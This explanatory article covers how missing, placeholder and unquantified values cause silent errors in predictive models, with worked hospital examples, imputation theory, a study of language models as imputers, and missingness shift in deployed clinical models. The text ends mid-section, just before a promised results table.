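# Missing and anomalous data as a hidden source of AI error

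## What counts as missing, anomalous or unquantified data

Missing data are values that a dataset should contain but does not. Statisticians have studied them since the 1930s, and the problem now also affects predictive models, language models and AI agents, which all work from records that people and instruments filled in imperfectly. Some fields are blank, and others hold a code for "unknown", a word where a number belongs, or a number so far from the rest that it should be checked. A program can usually turn any of these into an answer that looks much like any other.

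### One record, six entries

Here is an invented health-survey record for one man.

| Field | Entry | What a careful reader understands | What software may make of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | (blank) | He has a weight, and nobody wrote it down | A gap to skip, a 0, or an estimate |
| Cigarettes per day | 0 | He does not smoke | The number 0, or a gap if the program treats zeros as empty |
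| Weeks pregnant | not applicable | No such number exists | A gap, the same as the missing weight |
| Monthly income ($) | 9999 | Unknown, but the form demanded a number | An income of $9,999 |
| C-reactive protein (mg/L) | below 5 | Somewhere from 0 up to 5 | A gap, or 5 once the word is gone |
| Pain | high | Somebody's judgement, on no stated scale | A gap, or whatever number a programmer chose for "high" |

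Two of the six, the blank weight and the income recorded as 9999, are missing values in the strict sense, meaning that a true value exists or might exist but is not in the record. "Below 5" and "high" are unquantified fields, which hold words, a bound or a phrase such as "not assessed" where a number should be. They carry information, but in a form that cannot be used in arithmetic.

A value that is "not applicable" isn't missing. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) treats a field with no real-world value behind it as a flaw in the database's design. The distinction matters when filling gaps. In *2.2 Concepts in incomplete data*, a section of his online textbook, Stef van Buuren gives the example of a clinical trial that measures quality of life. If a living patient's score is missing, the score exists but wasn't observed. A patient who has died has no score,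 so it makes little sense to estimate one. In *ITU-DESC*, Kavaklı and Tek (2026) built a dementia risk score from UK Biobank, a study of some 500,000 British volunteers. They excluded every "year of diagnosis" field, partly because their procedure filled all gaps and would have given diagnosis dates to people who never had the disease.

A zero can also stand for a missing value. Van Buuren gives the example of a questionnaire that asks people to tick each disease they have. An unticked box may mean "no" or that the person skipped the question, and the data don't show which. Kavaklı and Tek could distinguish the two in UK Biobank's multiple-choice questions. They entered 0 where a participant answered but did not select an option, and left the value missing where the participant gave no answer. Biologists often can't make this distinction. As Fan (2026) points out in *An Interdisciplinary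 and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, a zero in single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity one cell at a time, can mean that the gene was inactive or that the instrument failed to detect it.

The 9999 is a placeholder code, a value that someone enters to mean "unknown" and that software can read as a real number. Bhadauria and colleagues trace such codes to people who invent an answer for privacy, to defaults and guesses, and to compulsory fields for which no value exists yet. In their example, a new employee has not supplied a tax number by the day of hiring, so somebody types 12 345 678 901. The database accepts it because it rejects only empty fields, and the made-up number is harder to find than a blank would have been.

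How easily a person can spot a code for missing data depends on the column. *Data Smells* (2022) notes that the number 999 is suspicious anywhere. In a column known to hold ages, it suggests a missing entry. But a monthly income of 9999 could be real. Undocumented codes are hard for both analysts and their tools to recognise, according to *Data Smells in Public Datasets* (2022).

Overzealous cleaning can delete real data. *Reading the Data Back* (2026) describes a column of genuine counts with the values 0, 50 and 100. A cleaning step deleted the 100 as a placeholder code, and the software then classified the column as two-valued. The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that deleting every number that looks like a code isn't a safe fix.

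### What "below 5" does to an average

C-reactive protein is a blood marker of inflammation, and laboratories often report a low result only as an upper bound. If a patient's four readings are 12, 8, below 5 and below 5, anyone calculating the mean has to decide how to treat the last two.

Replacing each of the two readings below the limit of 5 with 0 gives a mean of (12 + 8 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 5. Replacing each with half the limit, 2.5, gives 6.25, and replacing each with the limit itself gives 7.5. If the clinic calls back every patient whose mean exceeds 6, the same blood leads to a call under the second and third methods but not the first.

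Dropping the two awkward readings is the worst of the four options, although it looks cautious. It gives a mean of 10, but the true values of those two readings are below 5, so the mean of all four must be below 7.5.

A value recorded as "high" is even harder to use because it gives no bound. A programmer who maps low, medium and high to 1, 2 and 3 assumes, without any measurement, that the step from low to medium equals the step from medium to high.

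### Why the value is absent

How an analyst can safely handle a missing value depends on the missing-data mechanism, the process that determines which values are absent. The statistician Donald Rubin sorted these mechanisms into three classes in 1976, and the man's missing weight can illustrate all three.

Perhaps the clinic's scale ran out of batteries, an example from *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, another section of van Buuren's textbook. The weights are then missing completely at random (MCAR). Every person had the same chance of a blank, whatever they weighed:

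P(blank | recorded values, unrecorded values) = P(blank)

Or perhaps men refuse to give their weight more often than women do, while heavy men refuse no more often than light men. Fan uses this case for data that are missing at random (MAR). The name is a poor one, because the pattern is far from haphazard. It means that the chance of a blank depends only on things that are in the file, here the person's sex:

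P(blank | recorded values, unrecorded values) = P(blank | recorded values)

Heavier people might instead refuse to give their weight because they are heavy. The weights are then missing not at random (MNAR), which means the chance of a blank depends on the missing weight itself, even after the analyst accounts for everything in the file. In this case, the formula does not simplify.

The first mechanism only reduces precision. Under the second, a plain average of the recorded weights is skewed towards women's weights, but the averages within each sex are unbiased, and an analyst can recombine them to correct the overall average. The third biases the averages within each sex too. "Below 5" falls under the third mechanism whenever software turns it into a blank, since the reading is missing because it is low.

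An analyst generally cannot tell from the file whether its gaps are of the second or the third kind. Suppose that of 100 men, 30 report weighing 70 kg, 30 report 90 kg and 40 refuse to answer. Two explanations fit this file exactly. In the first, half of the 100 men weigh 70 kg and half weigh 90 kg, each man refuses with probability 0.4, and the true mean is 80 kg. In the second, all 40 men who refused weigh 90 kg, and the true mean is 84 kg.

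Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that the example generalizes. They split any fitted MNAR model into two factors. The first describes the recorded values together with the pattern of blanks, and the second describes the absent values, given the recorded ones and the pattern. The recorded data provide evidence only about the first factor, so Molenberghs and colleagues keep it and replace the second with a version that doesn't depend on the pattern of blanks. The result is an MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well as the original but predicts different values for the blanks.

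There are exceptions to this general claim. An analyst who commits in advance to a restrictive enough model may find that the data contradict it. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives examples with two yes-or-no variables in which the model has 7 free parameters but the recorded data, blanks included, can vary in 8 ways, so a test can detect a bad fit. But such a test depends on the model's restrictions, and Molenberghs and colleagues stress that the recorded data cannot verify those.

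The remaining guide is knowledge of how the values came to be missing. In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators should defend the MAR assumption by naming the causes it requires, not simply invoke it, as is common. Van Buuren suggests checking against outside data or measuring something related. For example, teenagers who avoid being weighed may not mind having their waist measured. Using a related variable needs care, because Mathur and colleagues show that including an extra variable, even one with no gaps, can create a link between a value and its absence that was not there before. In their analysis of a Stockholm health survey, they concluded that income was such a variable and that including it had pulled the estimates towards zero.

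Experimenters avoid this difficulty by deleting values themselves, so they know which mechanism applies. In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 20 per cent of the values in 29 datasets under each mechanism in turn, removing high values most often for the MNAR condition. A hospital that receives an incomplete file can see that the gaps are not MCAR but cannot tell from the data whether they are MAR, the same problem that the University of York's *Types of missing data* describes for a set of depression scores.

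Informative missingness means that the absence of a value helps to predict the outcome. Kavaklı and Tek give the example of a blood test that is unavailable more often among people who later develop dementia. A model can learn from this absence whether or not the values are missing at random.

### Three kinds of outlier

An outlier is a value or record far from the rest. That distance is reason enough to check it, so Bhadauria and colleagues class outliers as indicators of a possible error. In their sample payroll, most salaries fall between 40,000 and 80,000, but two are far outside that range.

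The payroll contains two anomalous salaries, -65,000 and 205,000. The first is a recording error, since no job pays a negative salary, and the true figure is 65,000. The second belongs to the head of security and matches the list of correct values, so it is rare but true. An analyst who deletes both removes an error but also falsifies the payroll by dropping a real salary.

The third kind is a case that fits none of the system's categories. Imagine a program that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy" and receives an image of a broken rib. The image is accurate, and it is not unusual in a hospital. If the program can output only those two labels, it will give the image one of them. Correcting the record would not help, so someone has to add a category or send the case elsewhere.

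Many wrong values are not outliers. Bhadauria and colleagues describe time clocks with small faults that change contract workers' pay by a few tens of dollars from one payroll run to the next. Tests for extreme values will not flag any of those salaries.

### Why the errors stay hidden

A silent error is a wrong output with no sign that anything failed. The word "high" in a column of numbers tends to stop the program with an error message, so somebody investigates. A common repair is to turn every entry that is not a number into a blank. The program then runs to the end, but it may now produce a silent error, because "high", "below 5" and "not applicable" have all become the same empty cell.

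The format of the output doesn't show whether data was missing. A risk score of 0.31 looks the same whether the income used to calculate it was real or a placeholder code. Analysis tools typically skip blanks when they compute summary statistics, so a mean weight from 600 people can look the same as one from 1,000.

Average accuracy also reveals little when few records are affected. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 records with 90 per cent accuracy. If 50 of them then contain a placeholder code and the model gets all 50 wrong, accuracy falls to 89.55 per cent. Two test samples of this size could easily differ by that much by chance. The overall figure doesn't show that the failure rate for those 50 people is 100 per cent, or whether they all come from the one clinic that uses 9999 as its placeholder.

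Organisations that cannot check every record often rely on an exception report, which lists the records that broke a rule or crossed a threshold for a person to review. A report that lists only blank fields would include the man's missing weight but omit his income of 9999.

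## How predictive models handle missing values

Most prediction methods need a number in every field, so someone has to decide how to handle blanks before a model can learn from an incomplete record or score one. They can drop incomplete records, fill the blanks with estimates, add a column that marks which values were blank, or use a decision tree, which can process blanks directly. All of these options produce a full set of predictions, but some produce badly wrong ones for the people whose values are missing.

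A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. A hospital had 1,000 patients and gave 200 of them a certain blood test. Of those 200, 60 (30 per cent) fell ill. Doctors saw no reason to test the other 800, of whom 16 (2 per cent) fell ill. The hospital wants a model that estimates each patient's risk from the test result.

### What the best prediction depends on

Suppose a record has d fields. Let M be a row of ones and zeros that marks each field as blank (1) or recorded (0), and let Y be the outcome. A model can use M and the recorded values, but not the missing ones. If the aim is the smallest average squared error, the best possible prediction is

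best prediction = E[Y | recorded values, M]

The best prediction for a person with missing values is the average outcome among people with the same recorded values and the same blanks. The pattern of blanks (M) matters because it determines which values are available, and because a blank can itself help predict the outcome (informative missingness). For an untested patient at the hospital, the best prediction is the illness rate among the untested, 2 per cent.

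Each field can be blank or recorded, so d fields allow 2^d patterns of blanks. Ten fields allow 1,024 patterns, and 30 allow more than a billion. In *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, Josse, Prost and colleagues (2019) write the best predictor as a sum of 2^d separate models, one per pattern. Real files contain only some of these patterns, but often still too many to fit a separate model to each, so practical methods use approximations.

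### Dropping incomplete records

Deleting every record with a missing value can quickly shrink a dataset. If each of ten fields is blank for 10 per cent of people, independently of the others, only about 35 per cent of records (0.9^10) are complete. With 50 such fields, about 0.5 per cent would be complete.

Deleting incomplete records doesn't always bias the estimated relationships. If values are missing completely at random (MCAR), the complete records are a fair sample of all records. Josse and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that deletion leaves regression coefficients unbiased even when values are missing not at random (MNAR), as long as their absence doesn't depend on the outcome.

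A hospital can drop incomplete records when it trains a model, but it can't drop new patients who have missing values when it uses the model. Suppose the hospital trains a linear regression on the 200 tested patients, then fills in each untested patient's missing result with the mean test result. An ordinary regression line passes through the average outcome at the average input, so the model predicts a risk of 30 per cent, the tested patients' average, for each of the 800 untested patients. It therefore predicts 240 illnesses among them, but only 16 occur.

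The hospital will not notice this error if it checks the model on tested patients only, because the model predicted 60 illnesses among them and 60 occurred.

### Filling with a constant or a mean

The hospital could instead fill each blank with the mean test result before training and use all 1,000 records. The regression line passes through the whole group's average illness rate, 7.6 per cent, at that mean, so the model predicts about 61 illnesses among the 800 untested patients. It predicts about 15 among the 200 tested patients, but 60 occur. The predicted total of 76 is correct, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

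Mean filling also makes the data a less accurate description of the patients. Filling in 800 identical values cuts the variance of the test results to about a fifth of the variance among tested patients and pulls the correlation between the test and any other field towards zero. Statisticians therefore warn against mean filling when the goal is to estimate a relationship.

More careful methods estimate each missing value from the other fields in the record. MICE, short for multivariate imputation by chained equations, predicts each incomplete field from all the others and cycles through the fields repeatedly. A similar method, missForest, makes its estimates with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

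New records need the same treatment as the training records, whatever the method. A hospital that filled in missing values with the training mean must keep using that mean rather than compute a new one from this week's patients. Josse and colleagues note that many imputation programs make this hard because they fill in a table without saving the fitted estimates for reuse. Some analysts therefore impute the new data separately, which fails completely when the new data consist of one patient.

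### Multiple imputation

Filling in a missing value with a single estimate can mislead even when the estimate is good. In an example from Josse and colleagues, an input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is missing half the time, completely at random. For a given X, the outcome averages X². If we fill each blank with the mean of X, 1/2, the correct formula predicts 1/4, but the true average outcome for those blanks is 1/3.

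Multiple imputation draws many plausible values for each blank, makes a prediction from each one and averages the predictions. In this example the draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their squares average 1/3, as they should. Josse and colleagues prove that the method gives the best possible prediction for any incomplete record under these conditions:

- The analyst already has the best predictor for complete records, and knows how the missing values are distributed given the recorded ones.
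- Some fields are always recorded, and the pattern of blanks depends only on those fields.
- The outcome is a function of the full record plus noise that is unrelated to both the values and the blanks.

The hospital's data break the last two conditions if doctors chose whom to test from symptoms that nobody recorded. If the hospital fills in the missing results by drawing from those of tested patients, the predicted risks still average 30 per cent, and the model trained on tested patients still predicts about 240 illnesses. Josse and colleagues give a similar example in which the outcome averages X when X is recorded and 3X when it is blank. A model trained on complete records learns to predict X. Since the blank values of X average 1/2, the model predicts 1/2 for a blank after either mean filling or multiple imputation, but the best prediction is 3/2.

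Statisticians value multiple imputation chiefly because Rubin's variance formula counts differences between the filled-in copies of the data as extra uncertainty. But it can take a lot of computation in live prediction. Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, point out that an organisation may have to train several models and run each on several filled-in versions of every new record.

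### Adding a "was missing" indicator

An indicator is an extra column that holds 1 where a value was blank and 0 where it was recorded. Suppose the hospital fills the blanks with the mean, adds an indicator and fits a linear model to all 1,000 patients:

risk = a + b × (test result − mean) + c × indicator

For an untested patient the middle term is zero, so the predicted risk is a + c. For tested patients the last term is zero, and their average predicted risk is a. The model can therefore fit both groups, with a = 0.30 and c = −0.28. It now predicts a 2 per cent risk for each untested patient, or 16 illnesses in total.

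| Linear model | Illnesses predicted among 200 tested (60 occur) | Illnesses predicted among 800 untested (16 occur) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on tested patients, blanks filled with the mean | 60 | 240 |
| Trained on all patients, blanks filled with the mean | 15 | 61 |
| Trained on all patients, with mean filling and an indicator | 60 | 16 |

The repair lasts only as long as doctors go on ordering the test for the same reasons.

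*Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, 2020) shows that using an indicator in a linear model is equivalent to learning the filling value from the training data. If each unit on the blood test adds one percentage point of risk, then c = −0.28 has the same effect as filling every blank with a result 28 units below the mean. At that value the line gives the right average risk for untested patients, but the value need not resemble any of their true results.

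Values missing not at random sometimes make prediction easier, because their absence can carry information. Bertsimas and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no field that always equals the outcome and is blank for half the records. If the blanks are random, a model can do no better than guess one half for each blank, and its average squared error across all records is 1/8. If the field is blank exactly when the outcome is yes, a blank reveals the outcome and the error is zero.

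An indicator usually adds little when values are missing completely at random. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which neural networks were trained on 100,000 records with 50 fields and half of all entries deleted. When the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself (MNAR), adding indicators markedly improved predictions after both mean filling and MICE.

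### Decision trees

A decision tree sends each record through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the blood result above 50?", and predicts the average outcome of the training records that ended up in the same place. A record with a blank blood result can't pass through that test in the normal way. Tree programs have several rules for it, which Josse and colleagues compare:

- **Surrogate splits** substitute a test on another field, choosing the one that best reproduces the original split. If no substitute works better than sending every such record to the larger branch, the program does that. This is the default in the R package rpart.
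- **Probabilistic splits** send the record down a branch at random, in proportion to the number of records already on each side. An older program, C4.5, does this.
- **Block propagation** chooses the threshold from recorded values alone, then sends all the blanks together to whichever side gives the smaller error. Josse and colleagues attribute this rule to LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, which are long sequences of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.
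- **"Missing incorporated in attribute" (MIA)** includes the blanks in the search for the threshold. For each possible threshold, the program computes the error with all blanks on the left and with all blanks on the right. It also tries a split that simply separates blank from recorded. It keeps the option with the smallest error.

XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, uses MIA, as do the histogram-based boosted trees in the Python library scikit-learn. During training, the program picks a default direction for blanks at each split, and new records with a blank follow it. An analyst can get the same effect in other tree software by making two copies of each incomplete column, with the blanks set to an extremely low value in one and an extremely high value in the other.

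At the hospital, MIA can separate the 800 untested patients from the 200 tested ones at the first split. This reduces the sum of squared errors from 70.2, when the tree predicts the average risk of 7.6 per cent for everyone, to 57.7, when it predicts 2 per cent for untested patients and 30 per cent for tested ones. Later splits can use the blood result to distinguish among the tested patients. The tree needs no separate indicator for missing values, because it can split on whether the blood result is blank.

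Josse and colleagues also derive the error of each rule for a tree with one split, when the outcome equals a field whose values are missing completely at random. With 20 per cent of values missing and no useful second field, their formulas give an average squared error of about 0.041 for MIA, 0.042 for block propagation, 0.043 for probabilistic splits and 0.046 for surrogate splits. If a second field duplicates the first exactly, the error for surrogate splits falls to 0.021, the same as with no missing values. Surrogate splits are therefore a good choice when a file contains near-duplicate fields, such as two measures of kidney function.

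Results were similar for fully grown trees in their simulations, which used 1,000 training records and deleted 20 per cent of the values in three of nine fields. When values were missing completely at random (MCAR), most methods performed about equally. Missing incorporated in attributes (MIA) performed very well when high values went missing and when the absence of a value changed the outcome, whereas surrogate splits needed an added missingness indicator in those cases. But boosted trees using MIA did poorly in the 2021 simulations by Le Morvan and colleagues, possibly because trees approximate smooth curves with steps and the outcomes in those simulations were mostly smooth.

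### Why mean filling can still work for prediction

A flexible model can often separate mean-filled values from measured ones, even without a missingness indicator. After filling, 800 of the hospital's patients have exactly the same test result, which few if any tested patients share. A decision tree can isolate that value and assign it a risk of 2 per cent, so the filled number works as a code for "not tested".

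The theorems that make this precise concern universally consistent learning methods, whose average error approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow without limit, whatever the distribution of the data. Nearest-neighbour methods and suitably built decision trees have this property.

Josse and colleagues proved that filling with a constant and then applying such a method gives the best possible predictions in the limit. Their theorem requires the following:

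- Only one field has blanks, and its chance of being blank depends only on the other fields, which are always recorded, and varies continuously with them.
- The fields are continuous, with every combination of values in their range possible.
- The outcome is a bounded function of the full record plus noise that is unrelated to the values and the blanks.
- The analyst uses the same constant in training and in use.

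The result also holds for several incomplete fields if, given the complete fields, which values are missing does not depend on the values themselves. The constant does not have to be the mean. The theorem allows errors for a person whose real value equals the constant, but this has probability zero for a continuous field. A constant outside the possible range avoids that exception, although in the simulations it made single trees noticeably worse when data were missing completely at random (MCAR).

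Bertsimas and colleagues removed the restriction on why values are missing, again for one incomplete field. They showed that filling is optimal for a blank if and only if the model can tell, after filling, that the value was missing. Let α be the probability that a record showing the filling value was originally blank:

α = P(blank) / (P(blank) + P(recorded, and equal to the filling value))

Both probabilities are for people with the same values in the other fields. Suppose the hospital reports the blood test in whole numbers, and 10 tested patients have exactly the mean result. Then α = 800 / 810, or about 99 per cent. If 3 of those 10 fell ill, the model learns a risk of 19 / 810, or 2.3 per cent, for everyone with that result. That estimate is nearly right for the untested patients but far too low for the tested ones, whose risk is 30 per cent.

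The same formula shows why the common practice of filling blanks with the most frequent category is a poor choice. Many people really belong to that category, so α is well below 1. A separate category called "missing" avoids the problem. On 41 real tables with simulated outcomes, filling with the most frequent category lowered average accuracy by 0.027 to 0.057, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With real outcomes, Bertsimas and colleagues found no significant difference, so the theoretical loss may matter less in practice.

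These results reverse the usual advice about imputation. Flexible prediction methods benefit from filled values that stand out, whereas an analyst estimating a relationship wants them to look like real ones. Bertsimas and colleagues found on 52 tables that MICE almost never gave better predictions than mean filling, and sometimes gave slightly worse ones.

The 2021 theorem by Le Morvan and colleagues applies to any number of incomplete fields, any missing-data mechanism and almost every smooth filling rule, including rules that use the other fields. It still requires a universally consistent method. It also assumes that the fields are continuous with finite variance, and that the outcome equals a function of the full record plus noise that averages zero for every combination of recorded values and blanks.

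The proof relies on geometry. With three fields, complete records fill a three-dimensional space. After filling, records with one blank lie on a surface, those with two lie on a curve, and those with three lie at a single point. For almost all filling rules, the surfaces and curves for different patterns overlap so little that one can tell from a record's position which of its values were missing. A sufficiently flexible method can then learn the right prediction for each pattern.

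For the hospital, the condition on the noise holds if the untested patients are healthier only in ways that the blood test would have shown, but not if doctors also noticed something that is in neither the record nor the test. The theorem by Bertsimas and colleagues covers both cases because the hospital has only one incomplete field.

### Linear models and small samples

All three theorems assume unlimited data and a method that can learn any relationship. A linear model can't fit a spike at a single value, which is why it predicted 61 illnesses among the hospital's untested patients when missing values were filled with the mean and no indicator was added.

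If a linear model predicts an outcome that depends linearly on a single field, and that field's blanks are completely random, the overall mean is the best value to fill in. But if all values above some threshold are missing, the best value is the mean of the values above that threshold. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated this second case and found that a more flexible model could compensate for filling with the overall mean, but needed many more records.

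A linear model with several input fields can fail when values are missing, even if the outcome is exactly linear in the complete data. In an example from the 2020 paper by Le Morvan and colleagues, the outcome is X₁ + X₂, and X₂ is roughly the exponential of X₁. When X₂ is missing, the best prediction is X₁ + exp(X₁), which is not linear.

If the fields follow a bell-shaped joint distribution within each pattern of blanks, the best predictor is linear for each pattern, but each pattern needs its own coefficients. With d fields, that makes 2^(d−1) × (d + 2) coefficients in total, or 6,144 for ten fields. In the simulations, this set of models needed about 15 records per coefficient, or close to 100,000 records, to reach the best possible accuracy. A single linear model that fills blanks with a constant and adds a missing-value indicator for each field has only 21 coefficients. It can't match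 the best predictor in general, but it needs far less data.

The best method depended on the sample size. In simulations with ten fields and values missing completely at random, a method that estimates one bell-shaped distribution from the incomplete data did best below about 1,000 records. Between 1,000 and 30,000 records, the best method was a small neural network that received zeros in place of missing values and an indicator of whether each field was missing. The full set of linear models did well only above 30,000 records. When larger values were more likely to be missing, the neural network did better than every other method, and MICE did poorly.

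Flexible methods have their own difficulty with small samples, because the relationship they must learn can have jumps. In the example where the outcome averages X², the best prediction is 1/4 for a recorded value of 1/2 but 1/3 for a blank filled with 1/2, so it jumps at that one point. Le Morvan and colleagues proved in 2021 that such jumps generally occur when an analyst fills each blank with its expected value given the rest of the record. The exception is when the model for complete data already gives the best predictions on the filled data, as a linear model does.

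Functions with jumps generally take more data to learn, but the practical effect may be modest. In the same paper's simulations, a neural network, which can only learn continuous functions, came close to the best possible accuracy when missing values were replaced with their true expected values. Those values were calculated from the formula that generated the data, which analysts of real records don't have.

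### Language models as imputers

The methods described so far estimate missing values only from the table itself. A language model can also use what it learned about the subject from text, such as the normal range of a blood test. In 2026, Mangussi and colleagues compared five language models with six other imputation methods at missing rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, under all three missingness mechanisms. The language models were Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 Nano, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Mistral's Devstral 2.

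Each language model received blocks of up to 40 rows and 10 columns, with instructions to return the same block with the gaps filled. It had no examples of the task and no web search. The score was the root mean squared error of the filled values divided by the range of the field, so 0.2 means a typical error of one fifth of the range.

The table gives the errors for the two best language models and two standard methods. The figures for public data are for a 20 per cent missing rate, and those for synthetic data are averages over the three rates.

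| Method | Public, MCAR | Public, MAR | Public, MNAR | Synthetic, MCAR | Synthetic, MAR | Synthetic, MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.308 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.422 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.345 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.433 |
| missForest | 0.242 | 0.283 | 0.453 | 0.188 | 0.224 | 0.425 |
| MICE | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.475 | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.429 |

On public data, the two language models had clearly smaller errors than the standard methods, though not on every table. On the hepatitis and Wisconsin breast cancer data, neither language model beat the other methods under any missingness mechanism or rate. On synthetic data, MICE did best under MCAR and MAR, and the four methods performed almost equally well under MNAR, but there were only nine synthetic tables and results varied widely among them.

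Mangussi and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training. The public tables are famous teaching datasets, such as measurements of iris flowers, and the researchers chose them by asking a Gemini model for suggestions. The models' training data may well have included these datasets. The experiment can't show whether the models used general knowledge of flowers and medicine or relied partly on memorized copies of the tables. Only general knowledge would help with a hospital's own records.

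The study concludes that the advantage does not carry over to private data, but it tested no private records. Its evidence comes from the synthetic tables, which software generated and which describe nothing real. A private hospital file falls somewhere between public data and these tables, since a model's training data would not include the patients' records but may include a good deal about blood pressure and age.

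The study's measure of hallucination is also narrower than the usual meaning of the word. If a language model returned the wrong number of columns, left a gap or broke the required format, the program tried again, up to three attempts in all. If all three failed, the program filled the block with column means, and the researchers counted this fallback as a sign of hallucination. On the synthetic data, this happened in 14.94 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1 Nano, 1.85 per cent for Devstral 2 and never for the other three models.

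A number in the right format never triggers the fallback, however wrong it is. Gemini and Claude had a fallback rate of zero on the synthetic tables, even though their errors there were larger than MICE's under two of the three mechanisms. The prompt also forbade "NaN" (a standard code for a missing number) and "?" as answers, so a model with no basis for an estimate still had to supply one.

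## When the pattern of missing data changes after a model is deployed

A model that has learned from patterns in missing values can fail when the reasons for those missing values change, even if its patients or customers stay the same. For example, a hospital might start giving everyone a test that it used to reserve for worrying cases, a bank might make an optional field compulsory, or a data feed might break.

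The hospital in the previous section tested 200 of its 1,000 patients. Sixty of those 200 fell ill, as did 16 of the 800 it didn't test. Suppose its model predicts illness only from whether a test result is on file, giving a risk of 30 per cent if there is one and 2 per cent if there isn't. The model predicts 76 illnesses in total, which matches the number that occurred.

The hospital then admits 1,000 similar patients and tests all of them. The model gives each one a 30 per cent risk and so predicts 300 illnesses, but 76 occur, as before. If the laboratory feed fails instead and every result arrives blank, the model predicts 20 illnesses.

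The table compares this model with a cruder one that gives every patient the average risk of 7.6 per cent. Lower squared errors are better.

| Situation | Illnesses predicted (76 occur) | Sum of squared errors | Same sum for the cruder model | Patients above a 10 per cent alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients tested | 76 | 57.7 | 70.2 | 200 |
| All 1,000 tested | 300 | 120.4 | 70.2 | 1,000 |
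| Feed fails, all results blank | 20 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 0 |

The failed feed adds 15.7 to the squared error, a quarter of what universal testing adds, because most patients stay well and a low prediction is about right for them. But the alarm no longer goes off for anyone, including the 60 ill patients whose doctors had ordered tests.

Smaller changes also affect the prediction. Each extra test adds 0.28 to the predicted total, so an increase from 200 to 300 tests raises the total from 76 to 104.

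A model that also uses the test result may correct part of this error. Suppose again that each unit on the blood test adds one percentage point of risk. If the 800 newly tested patients average 10 units lower than the original 200 patients, the model predicts 220 illnesses instead of 300. It predicts the correct total only if they average 28 units lower.

### Two risks a model can estimate

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) uses the term "missingness shift" for a missing-data mechanism that differs between a model's development, evaluation and use. Developers can cause such a shift if they fill blanks in the training data with measurements that won't be available when the model is in use.

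One example is a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. Someone with a brain injury may be unable to answer, so the model predicts a higher risk when the field is blank and a lower risk when it is filled in. If the hospital later began getting prescription records from pharmacies, the field would be filled in for unconscious patients too. The model would then lower its risk estimate for them as if they had been able to answer.

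Catoire and colleagues distinguish two risks that a model might estimate, where M again marks which fields are blank:

missingness-conditional risk = P(Y | recorded values, M)

missingness-unconditional risk = P(Y | recorded values)

For a patient with no blood result, the conditional risk at the hospital is 2 per cent and the unconditional risk is 7.6 per cent. The conditional risk is more accurate while the pattern of missing data stays the same, but a correct estimate of the unconditional risk remains correct when the pattern changes.

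The unconditional risk is harder to learn. For a patient with a blood result of 50, it is the illness rate among everyone whose result is 50 or would have been 50 if the hospital had tested them. The file has no results for the 800 untested patients, so the hospital has to assume something about them to get a robust model.

### An infection model on a live feed

The pattern of missing data changes partly because developers usually train models on records extracted long after the event, when staff have filled in late entries and corrected mistakes. A live model has to work with what is in the system that day.

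Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the effect at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their model predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from a research database, then ran it on a live feed from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing the scores to staff. Later they extracted the same 2020–21 stays from the research database to separate changes in patients and care from changes in data extraction.

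They measured the model's performance with the AUROC and the Brier score. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who became infected above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
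| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUROC fell by 0.011 in total. Changes in patients and care over time raised it by 0.005, and the switch to the live feed lowered it by 0.016, so the abstract names data extraction as the main cause of the loss. That is a generous reading, because the 95 per cent interval for the total fall, −0.033 to 0.056, includes zero. Changes over time also contributed more than extraction to the rise in the Brier score, about 0.023 compared with about 0.003.

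The averages hid some large individual errors. For 46 stays, the live score and the later score differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of those stays, the live system had failed to run on many days, usually more than seven.

Some of the differences between the live and research data were missing values. For example, a flag for an abnormal laboratory result could appear up to a day after the result itself. Other differences arose because staff cancelled or changed medication orders after entering them, and because the two systems coded patients' locations differently. Medication history mattered most. In the first half of the live period, replacing its live values with those from the research database raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

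### A change of diagnosis codes

A change of coding system can empty a field that a model relies on, even when the information is still in the record. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied this in *AI Gone Astray*, using models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital that switched from ICD-9, an international set of diagnosis codes, to its successor, ICD-10, in October 2015.

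Yang and colleagues trained models on patients from 2008–10 and tested them on later years. They based the inputs on the published input list for a commercial model from Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital records software. They then trained and tested the models again without the diagnosis codes. The table gives the AUROCs.

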